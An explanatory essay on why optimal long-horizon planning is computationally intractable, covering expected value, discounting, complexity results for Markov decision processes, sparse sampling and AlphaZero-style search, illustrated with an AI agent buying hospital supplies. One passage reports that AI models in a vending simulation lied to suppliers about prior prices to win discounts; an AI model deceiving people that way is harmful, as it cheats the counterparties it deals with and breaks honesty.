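# Computational limits on consequentialist planning and the design of AI agents

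## What would it mean for an agent to act on all the consequences?

Consequentialist planning means choosing actions by predicting what they will lead to and comparing the results. Economists have long modelled people this way, and AI researchers have built many of their systems on the same model. A chess program plans like this when it compares the positions its possible moves lead to, and a family does so more loosely when deciding whether to move to another city. But most actions have consequences that continue long after anyone stops tracking them and that affect people the chooser never meets. Computer scientists have proved limits on how much of this any machine can calculate. Economists and moral philosophers have older arguments about how to choose when the consequences can't all be calculated. These proofs and arguments bear on how engineers should build AI agents (programs that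 take long series of actions toward a goal with little supervision) if no agent can act on all the consequences.

### Expected value

An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it needs a way to compare uncertain prospects. The standard one is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action with n possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and values v₁ to vₙ:

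EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Consider an AI agent that buys a hospital's supplies for a year. This is close to commercial practice. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, advises hospitals to prepare for supply rooms that predict demand and start reorders with minimal human involvement. Suppose (the figures are invented) that switching to a new saline supplier would save the hospital $60,000 on the contract, but that the supplier has a 0.1 probability of failing to deliver, in which case emergency purchases would cost $500,000. The expected value of switching is 60,000 − 0.1 × 500,000, or $10,000. A maximizer, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected value by its own estimate, switches. If the probability of failure is 0.15, the expected value is −$15,000 and the maximizer keeps the current supplier. The decision depends on a difference of five percentage points, which nobody in the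 hospital could measure.

The values need not be sums of money. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) explains why with an old example, a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. The expected winnings are infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Economists therefore measure the value of outcomes by "utility", a number for how much an outcome matters to the person choosing.

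### Choosing step by step

The hospital's buyer has more than one choice to make. It orders every day, and Tuesday's order changes what is on the shelf on Wednesday. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, lay out the usual vocabulary for such problems. A state is a description of the world at one moment: here, the stock of every item, the deliveries on the road, the patients on the wards and the finances of each supplier. An action is anything the agent does to change the state, such as placing an order. An observation is what the agent gets to see, which includes the stock count and leaves out the supplier's finances. A reward is a number for how good a state is, and actions may carry costs that reduce the total. When the agent sees only part of the state, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. ("Markov" means that the present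 state holds everything about the past that helps to predict the future.)

What the agent has to choose is then a policy, a complete specification of what it does after each history of observations. The expected value of a policy π is

EV(π) = Σ Pr(h | π) · V(h)

where h is one complete history that the world might follow, Pr(h | π) is the probability of that history if the agent follows π, and V(h) is the history's total value. This is the same weighted sum as before, over whole histories instead of single outcomes.

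A total needs a place to stop. The horizon is how many steps, or how much time, ahead the agent counts consequences. It can be a fixed number of steps. If there is no fixed end, the rewards may add up to infinity under every policy and leave nothing to compare, so modellers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers use as a rough horizon. A γ of 0.9 gives 10 steps and a γ of 0.99 gives 100. Boutilier and colleagues say that discounting suits a process that might end at any step with probability 1−γ, as when a robot breaks down. Such a process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. The horizon is only rough, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 percent of its face value, while one 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent. *General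 Discounting versus Average Reward* instead measures the horizon by how many steps it takes to reach half of the total weight, which is only 69 steps at γ = 0.99. For a buyer that orders once a day, the rough horizon at γ = 0.99 is a little over three months, and a rough horizon of one year takes a γ of about 0.9973.

These small differences can reverse a decision. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a choice between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 200 four steps later. At γ = 0.4 the later reward is worth 5.12, so the agent takes the 10. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5, so the agent waits. In the paper's other example, one branch again gives 10 immediately, and the other gives nothing, then 50, then −50. An agent with a very short horizon takes the 10. At γ = 0.5 it chooses the branch with the 50, but at γ = 0.9 it returns to the 10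 because the loss now counts nearly as much as the gain. A longer horizon therefore does not move an agent steadily toward the choice it would make if it counted every consequence. It may fix one mistake and introduce another, and an agent that stops counting at any particular point cannot tell which has happened.

Even an agent with unlimited computing power needs a choice of horizon. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, designed to do well in any computable environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the choice of horizon as the one significant arbitrary element in AIXI. An agent's horizon is also different from how long it stays switched on. In *MerchantBench*, a 2026 test in which language-model agents managed e-commerce businesses over 48 year-long runs, agents sometimes stopped acting or failed to respond to delayed feedback. The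 best set-up finished with 27.3 percent of the net assets that human participants reached.

### Where a hospital's orders lead

Now suppose the buyer tries to count every consequence. It finds a cheaper source for a generic injectable drug and saves a few dollars a vial. Some effects of that order show up in the hospital's accounts. Others reach the supplier and, through it, every other hospital.

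Generic drug prices in the United States are already low enough to worry people who study supply. Hernandez (2023), in testimony to the US Senate's finance committee, argued that hospitals and pharmacies have an incentive to buy at the lowest acquisition cost, that mergers among purchasers have pushed prices down further, and that this pressure threatens the supply of some generics. CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on* summarizes consistent figures from the 2025 shortage report of US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for American medicines. Generic injectables in shortage cost $20 on average, against $169 for those in good supply. Manufacturers discontinued 170 drugs in 2025, up from 106 the year before. The average shortage had lasted 5.3 years, far beyond the end of the buyer's own year. The link between low prices and shortages is only a correlation, and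 the report also cites complex manufacturing, quality problems and the concentration of factories in a few places. Nobody knows how much one hospital's bargain adds to the risk of a shortage. The added risk is probably tiny, but the harm is large if it causes one.

The survey *Impact of drug shortages on the work of hospital pharmacists in Japan* found that when a drug runs short, pharmacists spend a notable amount of time gathering information and looking for alternatives. Doctors then prescribe drugs they know less well, and medication errors become more common, according to *Drug supply shortages and their perceived consequences for patients*. A decision to save money in January can therefore lead, years later, to a patient in a different hospital getting the wrong dose.

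Global expected value is expected value over all the consequences for everyone they affect. To choose by it, the buyer would need a complete list of its options, every possible outcome of each option, and the probability and value of each outcome. The list of options is the first to become unmanageable, even if the hospital stocked only one item. Suppose that each morning for ten days the buyer sees a stock reading of "low" or "fine" and either orders or does not. A policy has to specify what the buyer does after every possible sequence of readings so far. There are 2,046 such sequences, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits.

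The states multiply in the same way. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot with five possible locations. Tracking whether mail has arrived makes ten states, and tracking whether the robot is carrying mail doubles the number to twenty. Even without including any patients, a storeroom of 1,000 items, each either in stock or out, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

A problem can be easy even when it has a huge number of possible solutions. A navigation program can find the shortest route among more routes than it could ever list, because the structure of road networks lets it rule out most of them without examining them. Determining whether planning in general allows such shortcuts requires the hardness theorems of complexity theory.

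### Four obstacles

Several difficulties prevent any agent from acting on all the consequences of its actions. Discussions often conflate these difficulties, but they have different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

One problem is that there is too much to calculate. Even with a perfect model of the hospital and its suppliers, including every probability and the correct value of every outcome, the buyer would still have to find the best policy among all the candidates. Faster computers and better algorithms help with this.

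More computation helps much less when the problem is too little information. Nobody knows in January whether a storm will close a saline factory in September, and the data available in January may not be enough to predict this, however long a computer works on them. Some events don't even have an agreed probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Naudé explains that in both economics and AI, the agent usually starts with subjective probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Where the starting probabilities should come from is still disputed.

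Other facts are known to somebody, but not to the buyer. A nurse has noticed that the cheaper gloves tear. A manager at the supplier's plant knows that a filling machine is about to fail and has good reason to keep quiet. The economist Friedrich Hayek based a case against central planning on knowledge of this kind. Collecting more data captures some of it, but people have to be willing to share what they know, and some of it may be a habit or knack that they have never put into words.

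The remaining obstacle is a mistaken measure of value. Naudé writes the effects of a decision on others as an extra term that the chooser should subtract from its own utility, and calls the resulting problem "formidable". Designers can also leave the term out. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and sets prices, under instructions that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, a supplier matched a fake quote, so the lie was a good move by the measure in use. Lying was not necessary to do well, however,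 since GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the three and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

More calculation does not fix a bad measure of outcomes. A hospital buyer that values only its budget will use a faster computer to find more ways of saving money that leave other people worse off.

### The substitutes, and an argument for choosing among them

Designers have several alternatives to global expected value. A rule is a standing requirement or prohibition that the agent does not recalculate case by case, such as "never let the stock of an emergency drug fall below ten days' use". A heuristic is a decision method that saves computation by ignoring some of the available information, such as reordering whatever the hospital used last month. With bounded lookahead, the agent searches a limited number of steps ahead and then estimates the value of the position reached; the buyer might simulate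 two weeks of deliveries and then score the remaining stock. With mild optimization, the agent pursues a goal without searching for the option that scores highest on it. The best-known form is satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough, such as the first contract that keeps the wards supplied within budget.

Many people who notice the limits on planning draw a conclusion about design from them. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

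1. No agent can compute global expected value, or approximate it with a guarantee on the size of the error.
2. So every agent acts on some substitute for it.
3. Substitutes fail in different ways, and hard optimization of a faulty estimate fails worst.
4. So designers should choose the substitute deliberately, and should prefer rules, heuristics or short lookahead.

The word "guarantee" matters in the first premise because a method without one can still do well on nearly every problem it meets, as most successful AI does. If the premise is true, the second follows easily. Naudé makes the same point about AI in particular, arguing that even a machine that calculates far better than people has finite resources and therefore bounded rationality. Present agents fall well short on much narrower measures. In the vending simulation, the best model had averaged about $15,500 by September 2026, while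 Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

But the second premise rules out less than it seems to. An agent that learns an estimate of long-run value and then searches as hard as it can for the action with the highest estimate is also acting on a substitute, so the first two premises give no reason not to build it. The case against building it depends entirely on the third premise, which is a claim about how agents behave, and no theorem about the difficulty of planning can establish it. The worry behind that premise is that a hard search tends to find the options whose value the estimate most exaggerates. How often that happens, and how bad the results are, depends on the estimate and the setting.

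The conclusion combines two recommendations. Designers might prefer rules or short lookahead because agents built that way do their jobs better, or because they do less damage when they go wrong. Each needs its own evidence, and neither follows from the fact that optimal planning is infeasible. That fact also doesn't make consequences irrelevant, since an act might be right because it has the best consequences even if no agent can use that standard to decide what to do.

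A simple heuristic can still cause harm, and hospital drug purchasing may be an example. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026), the organizations that buy on behalf of groups of American hospitals still choose overwhelmingly by lowest bid. This rule is very simple because it needs no forecast and no model of the supplier, but if Hernandez is right about price pressure, it is part of the reason the drugs run out.

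## How hard is it to compute the best long-range plan?

The argument for choosing a substitute assumes that no agent can compute global expected value or approximate it with guaranteed accuracy. The evidence for this comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory any program needs to solve them. Its theorems about planning concern an easier task than the hospital buyer's, because the planner already has a perfect model of the world, including every probability and reward, and only has to find the best policy.

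### How computer scientists grade problems

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions, such as "does this supply model allow a policy worth at least K?" for every possible model and every K. Each question is called an instance. Theorists judge a program by its worst performance on instances of each size n, where n is roughly the length of the instance when written out. Yes-or-no questions are enough because finding the best policy is at least as hard as deciding whether a good enough one exists, as Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) point out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*.

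The class P contains the tractable problems, those that some program can solve in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if no program can find one that quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP allows exponential time to solve a problem. NEXP allows exponential time just to check a proposed solution, which may itself be exponentially long. Undecidable problems lie outside all these classes because no program can answer every instance correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever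 stop.

Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. Most believe that P also differs from NP, which would mean that P differs from PSPACE, but nobody has proved either. A problem is "hard" for a class if a program can quickly translate every problem in the class into it, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

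### Too many policies to list

The hospital's buyer had only two actions and two possible stock readings, but far too many policies to list over ten days. Suppose instead that the agent plans for only five steps and, unlike the buyer, acts once before it has seen anything, as in the model of Bernstein and colleagues. There are then 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible sequences of observations and 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion. A computer that checks a billion policies a second would need about two seconds to evaluate them all.

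Over ten steps there are 1,023 sequences and 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. Doubling the horizon takes the planner from a list it can check in two seconds to one that no computer will ever finish. Whether a planner can avoid checking most of the list depends on what the agent sees and how its designers describe the world.

### From easy planning to undecidable planning

Planning is easiest when the agent sees the full state and the model is a table. The office robot that Boutilier and colleagues describe has seven actions and 400 states, one for each combination of location, tidiness, mail and coffee. A table giving the probability that each action leads from one state to another has 7 × 400 × 400 entries, or 1.12 million. The planner works backward from the end. With one step left, it compares the seven actions in every state and records the best value. With two steps left, an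 action is worth its immediate reward plus the average of the values just recorded, weighted by the probability of reaching each state. Planning ten steps ahead this way takes about 11 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second, even though there are 7⁴⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to every state at every step.

This method, dynamic programming, works because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. It puts the problem in P. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is also P-complete, so splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed it up much.

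When part of the state is hidden, the agent's history matters. The hospital's buyer cannot see a supplier's finances, so a late delivery last month is evidence about whether to order from that supplier today. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this hidden-state problem, called a POMDP, is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps. A modest amount of memory is enough because the planner can explore the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, keeping only each branch's value. But the tree has exponentially many branches, and no known method avoids visiting most of them in the worst case.

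Planning can also be hard when the agent can observe the full state, if a short description defines a very large number of states. A storeroom of 1,000 items, each in one of two conditions, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. That is too many to list in a table, so a designer would list the items and say how each action affects each one. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, illustrate such compact descriptions with a sand castle. Two features, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, make four states. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not. The description saves little over a table in this example, but each added yes-or-no feature lengthens it only slightly while doubling the number of states. Dynamic programming still works, but its running time is polynomial in the number of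 states and therefore exponential in the length of the description. Littman and colleagues report that the general problem is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. If plans must end after a polynomial number of actions, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

Now suppose the hospital has two buyers who see different shelves and can't talk while they work. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-complete. This holds even when the buyers' combined observations would reveal the whole state, and even when there are fewer steps than states.

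The proof starts from a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles that have to match their neighbors. The planning problem picks two squares at random, tells each agent about one of them, and asks each which tile belongs there. The agents avoid a penalty only if their answers fit a single legal tiling. Since neither knows the other's square, they have to agree on a whole tiling in advance, and the number of squares is exponential in the length of the grid's description. If the two agents shared everything they saw at every step, they would face the same problem as a single planner.

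The planning problem is undecidable when states are hidden and the plan has no fixed end. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no program can determine, for every such problem, whether some policy reaches a given value. The result covers total reward, with or without discounting, and average reward per step. A closely related problem, in which the agent sees nothing and chooses a list of actions, is undecidable even with only seven hidden states and five actions.

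Discounting helps an agent that will accept an approximate answer. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, everything after the hundredth step is worth less than 0.0003 in total, so the planner can drop it and solve a 100-step problem, which is hard but decidable. Average reward has no such cutoff. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) proves that no program can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best average reward. The proof turns any computer program into a planning problem. If the program eventually halts, some policy earns nearly 1 per step, and if it never halts, every policy earns nearly 0. Even a rough estimate of the best value would therefore solve the halting problem.

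### Where the hardness comes from

A translation of this kind is called a reduction. One of the simplest for planning starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT has a set of on/off switches and a list of clauses. Each clause specifies three switches and a position for each one. A setting of the switches satisfies a clause if at least one of those three is in its specified position. The problem is to decide whether some setting satisfies every clause.

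Lusena and colleagues describe how to turn this into a planning problem for an agent without memory. The agent sees the name of one switch at a time, but not which clause it comes from, and answers "up" or "down". A correct answer moves the process to the next clause, and a wrong one moves it to the next switch in the same clause. The agent earns 1 if it gets through every clause. If all three answers for a clause are wrong, the process ends with a reward of 0.

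Two clauses might be "A up, or B down, or C up" and "A down, or B up, or D up". An agent that always answers "up" satisfies the first clause with its answer about A. For the second clause, it is asked about A again, and "up" is wrong. It is then asked about B, answers "up" correctly, and collects the reward.

The agent cannot tell the two questions about A apart, so it has to answer them the same way. Each memoryless policy, a fixed table from the current observation to an action, is therefore one setting of the switches, and it earns 1 exactly when that setting satisfies every clause. The translation is quick because it needs only three states per clause and two for the endings. A program that quickly found the best memoryless policy could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP.

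The example also shows why dynamic programming fails here. A planner that sees the full state can choose the best action for each state separately. If some states look the same to the planner, it has to choose the same action in all of them, and a change that helps in one can hurt in another.

An agent with memory could cheat in this version by counting the questions and changing its answers to suit each clause. For agents that remember their observations, Lusena and colleagues use a more elaborate process. It records the position of one randomly chosen switch, without revealing which one, and ends the game if the agent later contradicts that record. Chance also sets some switch positions, which the agent is shown, so a good policy needs a response to every combination of positions that chance might produce. Problems with that structure are PSPACE-complete.

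### Settling for nearly the best

Many hard problems have fast algorithms that always get close to the optimum. Lusena and colleagues proved that POMDPs generally do not, so an engineer who would accept a policy worth 90 percent as much as the best one may still have no fast way to find it.

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a memoryless policy worth at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best one, for any ε below 1. This rules out even a guarantee of 1 percent of the best value. Suppose we change the rewards in the switch game so that the agent earns 200 for getting through every clause and 1 for failing. If some setting satisfies every clause, an algorithm with a 1 percent guarantee has to return a policy worth at least 2. Every policy earns either 1 or 200, so the algorithm must have found one that gets through every clause.

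The same limit applies to policies that can also depend on the time, even when the agent observes nothing else. For agents that remember their whole history, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the value of the best policy to within a fixed fraction unless P = PSPACE. The result is about the value because writing down the policy itself may take more than polynomial time.

An even more modest goal is to find a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one. Lusena and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm that always did this would also imply P = NP. In the original switch game, if any policy succeeds, the average is slightly above 0, and only perfect policies reach it. An agent that picked a policy at random would earn the average in expectation, but it would usually earn nothing.

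This matters for the proposal to replace planning with simple rules. A memoryless policy is about the simplest kind of rule, and following one takes almost no computation, but finding the best one is intractable if P ≠ NP. Mundhenk (2000) similarly showed, in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, that finding the best policy among those short enough to write down is complete for NP^PP, a class at least as hard as NP and no harder than PSPACE. Adopting rules reduces the agent's computation, but designers can't generally show that they have chosen the best rules, or even above-average ones.

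For fully observed worlds with compact descriptions, Lusena and colleagues proved that getting within any fixed amount of the best value is EXP-hard. This result needs no unproved assumption, but it is less relevant to practice than it may seem. The proof uses rewards far larger than any sum in a hospital's budget, so large that writing one out in full would take exponentially many digits.

### Planning by sampling

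An agent can choose one good action for its current state, take it, and then plan again, rather than write out a whole policy in advance. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) show what this approach can achieve when the agent sees the full state and has a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state.

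From the current state, the algorithm tries each of the k available actions C times in the simulator. It repeats this from each resulting state to a depth of H steps, then computes values from the deepest states back to the current one. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of its C sampled outcomes, and the value of a state is that of its best action. The agent takes the action with the highest value in the current state.

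The number of simulator calls is about (kC)ᴴ, however many states the world has, even infinitely many. The choice of action depends only on the average value, which a small sample can estimate well even though it gives a poor picture of everything that might happen next.

The number of calls grows exponentially with the horizon. With 10 actions and 10 samples of each, a search to depth 3 takes about 10⁶ calls. A search to depth 10 takes about 10²⁰, or more than 3,000 years at a billion calls a second. The proof requires far more than ten samples. Suppose no reward exceeds 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent must come within 1 of the best possible value, which is at most 10. With ten actions, the theorem's formulas then give a depth of 79 and about 59 billion samples of each action, or about 10⁹³⁰ calls for a single decision.

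A planner can avoid some of this computation by sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. This reduces the running time to about its square root. If only a few states are reachable, the planner can merge branches that lead to the same state, which keeps the tree small. It can also use bounded lookahead, but then the guarantee is only as good as the estimate of value where the search stops.

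But no improvement removes the exponent in general. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a world shaped like a tree. At every step the planner chooses left or right, and a single leaf, picked at random, holds a reward. Each simulator call gives information about only one branching point, so finding the reward takes on the order of 2ᴴ calls. For a hospital that orders daily and looks 100 days ahead, that is about 10³⁰ calls. The proof makes no assumption about whether P equals NP, but it does assume that the planner can only call the simulator. A planner that could read the simulator's code might find the reward's location there.

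### Which results rest on unproved assumptions

The hardness results differ in how firmly theorists have established them.

| Planning problem | What theorists have proved | Assumption needed to rule out a fast general method |
|---|---|---|
| Full state visible, model written as a table | A fast method exists | Not applicable |
| Best memoryless policy, or any fixed fraction of its value | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
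| Hidden state, limited steps, agent remembers its history | PSPACE-complete; the best value is equally hard to approximate | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Full state visible, compact description, no limit on steps | EXP-complete | None |
| Two agents with separate observations, limited steps | NEXP-complete | None |
| Near-best action using only a simulator, H steps ahead | About 2ᴴ calls in the worst case | None |
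| Hidden state, no fixed end, average reward | Undecidable, and no program can approximate the best value | None |

Until October 2026, theorists also had a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ. For 100 switches, that cuts 10³⁰ steps to about 10²¹, but the growth is still exponential. ETH implied that better methods would only reduce the base, as this one did from 2 to about 1.618.

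The hypothesis is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm, found by one of its models, that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both companies had their results checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Impagliazzo and Paturi joined the group that worked through OpenAI's proof, according to the *China Science Daily* report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, and the group wrote a clearer one before publication.

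The improvement is slight. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). If one ignores constants and uses natural logarithms, the exponent falls to a tenth of n only when there are about 10⁴³ switches. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm stops trying every possibility. The version in the main text tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ variables. The faster version in an appendix does so on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The published algorithm is therefore no faster than exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer, though later versions may have lower thresholds.

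All the results in the table still hold, because none of them depends on ETH. P versus NP is still open, and the refutation doesn't affect the proofs about EXP, NEXP and undecidability. It does remove the support for more exact claims about running time. Anyone who assumed ETH could use the switch game to argue that finding the best memoryless policy takes exponential time. Now the game shows only that it takes more than polynomial time, and only if P ≠ NP. The refutation also weakens one informal reason for believing that P ≠ NP, which is that decades of searching have found no fast algorithm for problems like 3-SAT. Before the refutation, the same searching had also failed to find a subexponential algorithm.

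### What the theorems imply for one hospital

A hardness theorem applies to an infinite family of problems, not to a single problem like the hospital's. Some policy is best for that hospital, and there is a program that simply prints it. The theorems rule out a single method that quickly finds the best policy for every hospital, including imaginary ones whose suppliers encode the clauses of a 3-SAT puzzle. They prove that hard instances exist, but not that any real supply chain is one of them.

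Lusena and colleagues qualify their own results by noting that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many instances. Some of the features that make an instance easy are known. In one maze that researchers use as a test, an agent needs only one bit of memory to act optimally, even though many of the corridors look the same. If each observation is compatible with only a few states, and the aim is to reach one of a fixed set of goals, a fast algorithm can get within a fixed margin of the best policy. Boutilier and colleagues argue that planning problems commonly have structure that a planner can exploit. In the storeroom, an order for gloves has no direct effect on the stock of saline, so a planner may be able to treat the two almost separately. The theorems are therefore consistent with AI agents doing well on many problems that belong to hard classes.

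A planning method that worked on last year's orders may fail on this year's, and for the hard classes of problem, no general proof can rule that out unless the method gives up speed. Lusena and colleagues conclude that testing may be the most appropriate way to judge an approximate planner, at least when answers are needed in reasonable time, but a test covers only the situations its designers thought to include.

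The theorems make the premise likely for global expected value, but they don't quite prove it. A buyer that counted every consequence for everyone would face hidden states, other agents with their own observations, a world far larger than any description of it, and no natural last step. Each of these makes planning hard in the worst case. The actual world might still have enough structure to allow a shortcut. But to guarantee one, someone would have to identify that structure and prove that it holds, and nobody has done so for anything as large as the drug supply.

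## How do AI agents manage long tasks if optimal planning is intractable?

Chess, generalized to boards of any size, is EXP-complete, so no program can play every position perfectly in polynomial time. Yet computers have beaten world champions since 1997, and AI agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person days. These successes are consistent with the hardness theorems because the theorems concern the worst case, and because successful agents don't attempt the calculation the theorems describe. Some agents use a learned estimate of distant outcomes instead of calculating them, and others divide the work into pieces and check each piece as they go. Both methods depend on conditions that only some long tasks meet.

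### A short search and a learned estimate

A chess game might last 80 moves, counting both players, with about 35 legal choices at each turn, which allows about 10¹²³ possible games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, ran only 800 short simulations before each move during training, and it became far stronger than any human player.

AlphaZero relies on a neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It also gives each legal move a probability, which is a guess at how much attention the move deserves. Before each move, the program repeats these steps:

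1. Start at the current position and follow the most promising moves until reaching a position that is not yet in the search tree.
2. Use the network to estimate that position's value and the probabilities of its moves, and add the position to the tree.
3. Send the value back along the path, so that each move's score becomes the average of all the values found beyond it. The sign flips at every turn, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

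In the first step, the most promising move is the one with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has tried all the moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.1 that the search has tried 50 times gets about 0.22. A move with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.3 that it has tried 5 times gets about 0.47, so the search examines the second move next, although the network thought it unlikely to be good. When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

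The network learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself. After each game, training adjusts the estimates for its positions toward the result and raises the probabilities of the moves that the search ranked highest. After tens of millions of games, the estimate for a position summarizes how games from similar positions ended. AlphaZero doesn't have to list the next 60 moves because the estimate already reflects their typical outcome.

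Looking ahead also reduces the damage from a wrong estimate, though sometimes not by much. If the agent has a perfect model of the world and its estimates are off by at most ε, a search H steps deep leaves an error of at most γᴴε in the value of each current action, where γ is the discount factor. Ten steps of search reduce this maximum error to 35 percent of ε when γ is 0.9, but only to 90 percent when γ is 0.99. An agent that gives more weight to the distant future therefore depends more on its estimates, whose accuracy nobody has proved.

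Board games suit this method unusually well because their rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and every game soon ends in an undisputed result.

### Why some long problems need little foresight

Many agents learn long tasks from much cruder information than AlphaZero uses. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. In theory, an agent exploring at random may need exponentially many trials in the worst case, yet such agents often learn quickly. To find out why, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, compared several theoretical predictions with the performance of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, in 155 environments. All the environments were deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

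An agent can score each available action by taking it, acting completely at random until the end, and averaging the total reward over many repetitions. In many environments, the action with the highest average is also the best action for an agent that would play perfectly afterwards. PPO tended to succeed in those environments and to struggle in the others.

Where the simple comparison fails, a short search may repair it. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random playouts, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With A actions available and T steps in the whole task, it simulates about T² · Aᵏ · m steps. The effective horizon combines k and m in one number:

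H = k + log_A(m)

using the cheapest combination that reliably finds the best actions. The total cost is then T² · Aᴴ, so the exponent is the effective horizon and not the length of the task. In a task with 4 actions and 100 steps, for example, k = 2 and m = 64 give an effective horizon of 5 and a cost of about 10 million simulated steps. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of actions.

A hospital choosing between two suppliers may face a short effective horizon, because the more reliable supplier is probably better even if the hospital orders carelessly afterward. But building a plant to make saline in-house is worthwhile only if a long series of later decisions goes right, so random playouts would make it look like a waste of money even if it were the best plan. The study therefore explains why some long tasks are easy, but it doesn't imply that most are. It also leaves out chance events,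 which are a large part of the hospital's problem.

### Language-model agents and the first wrong step

A language-model agent starts with a goal stated in words and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. If someone asks it to fix a billing program that overcharges customers, it might first reproduce the overcharge, then find the code responsible, change it and run the tests. Each of these is a subgoal with its own feedback. If a test fails, the agent learns that its change was wrong and plans again from there. The agent doesn't need to predict which change will work as long as it can try one, see what happens and undo it.

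This works less well if an early step can't be undone, or if nothing shows that it was a mistake. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied agents that answer questions by following links through a database of facts. In an invented example, the question is which country a film's director was born in. The film's "country" link looks relevant, but it gives the place of production, and the right first step is the "director" link. Each question in the study came with a part of the database guaranteed to contain a path to the answer, and nothing was random or hidden, so failures had to come from how the agent chose its steps.

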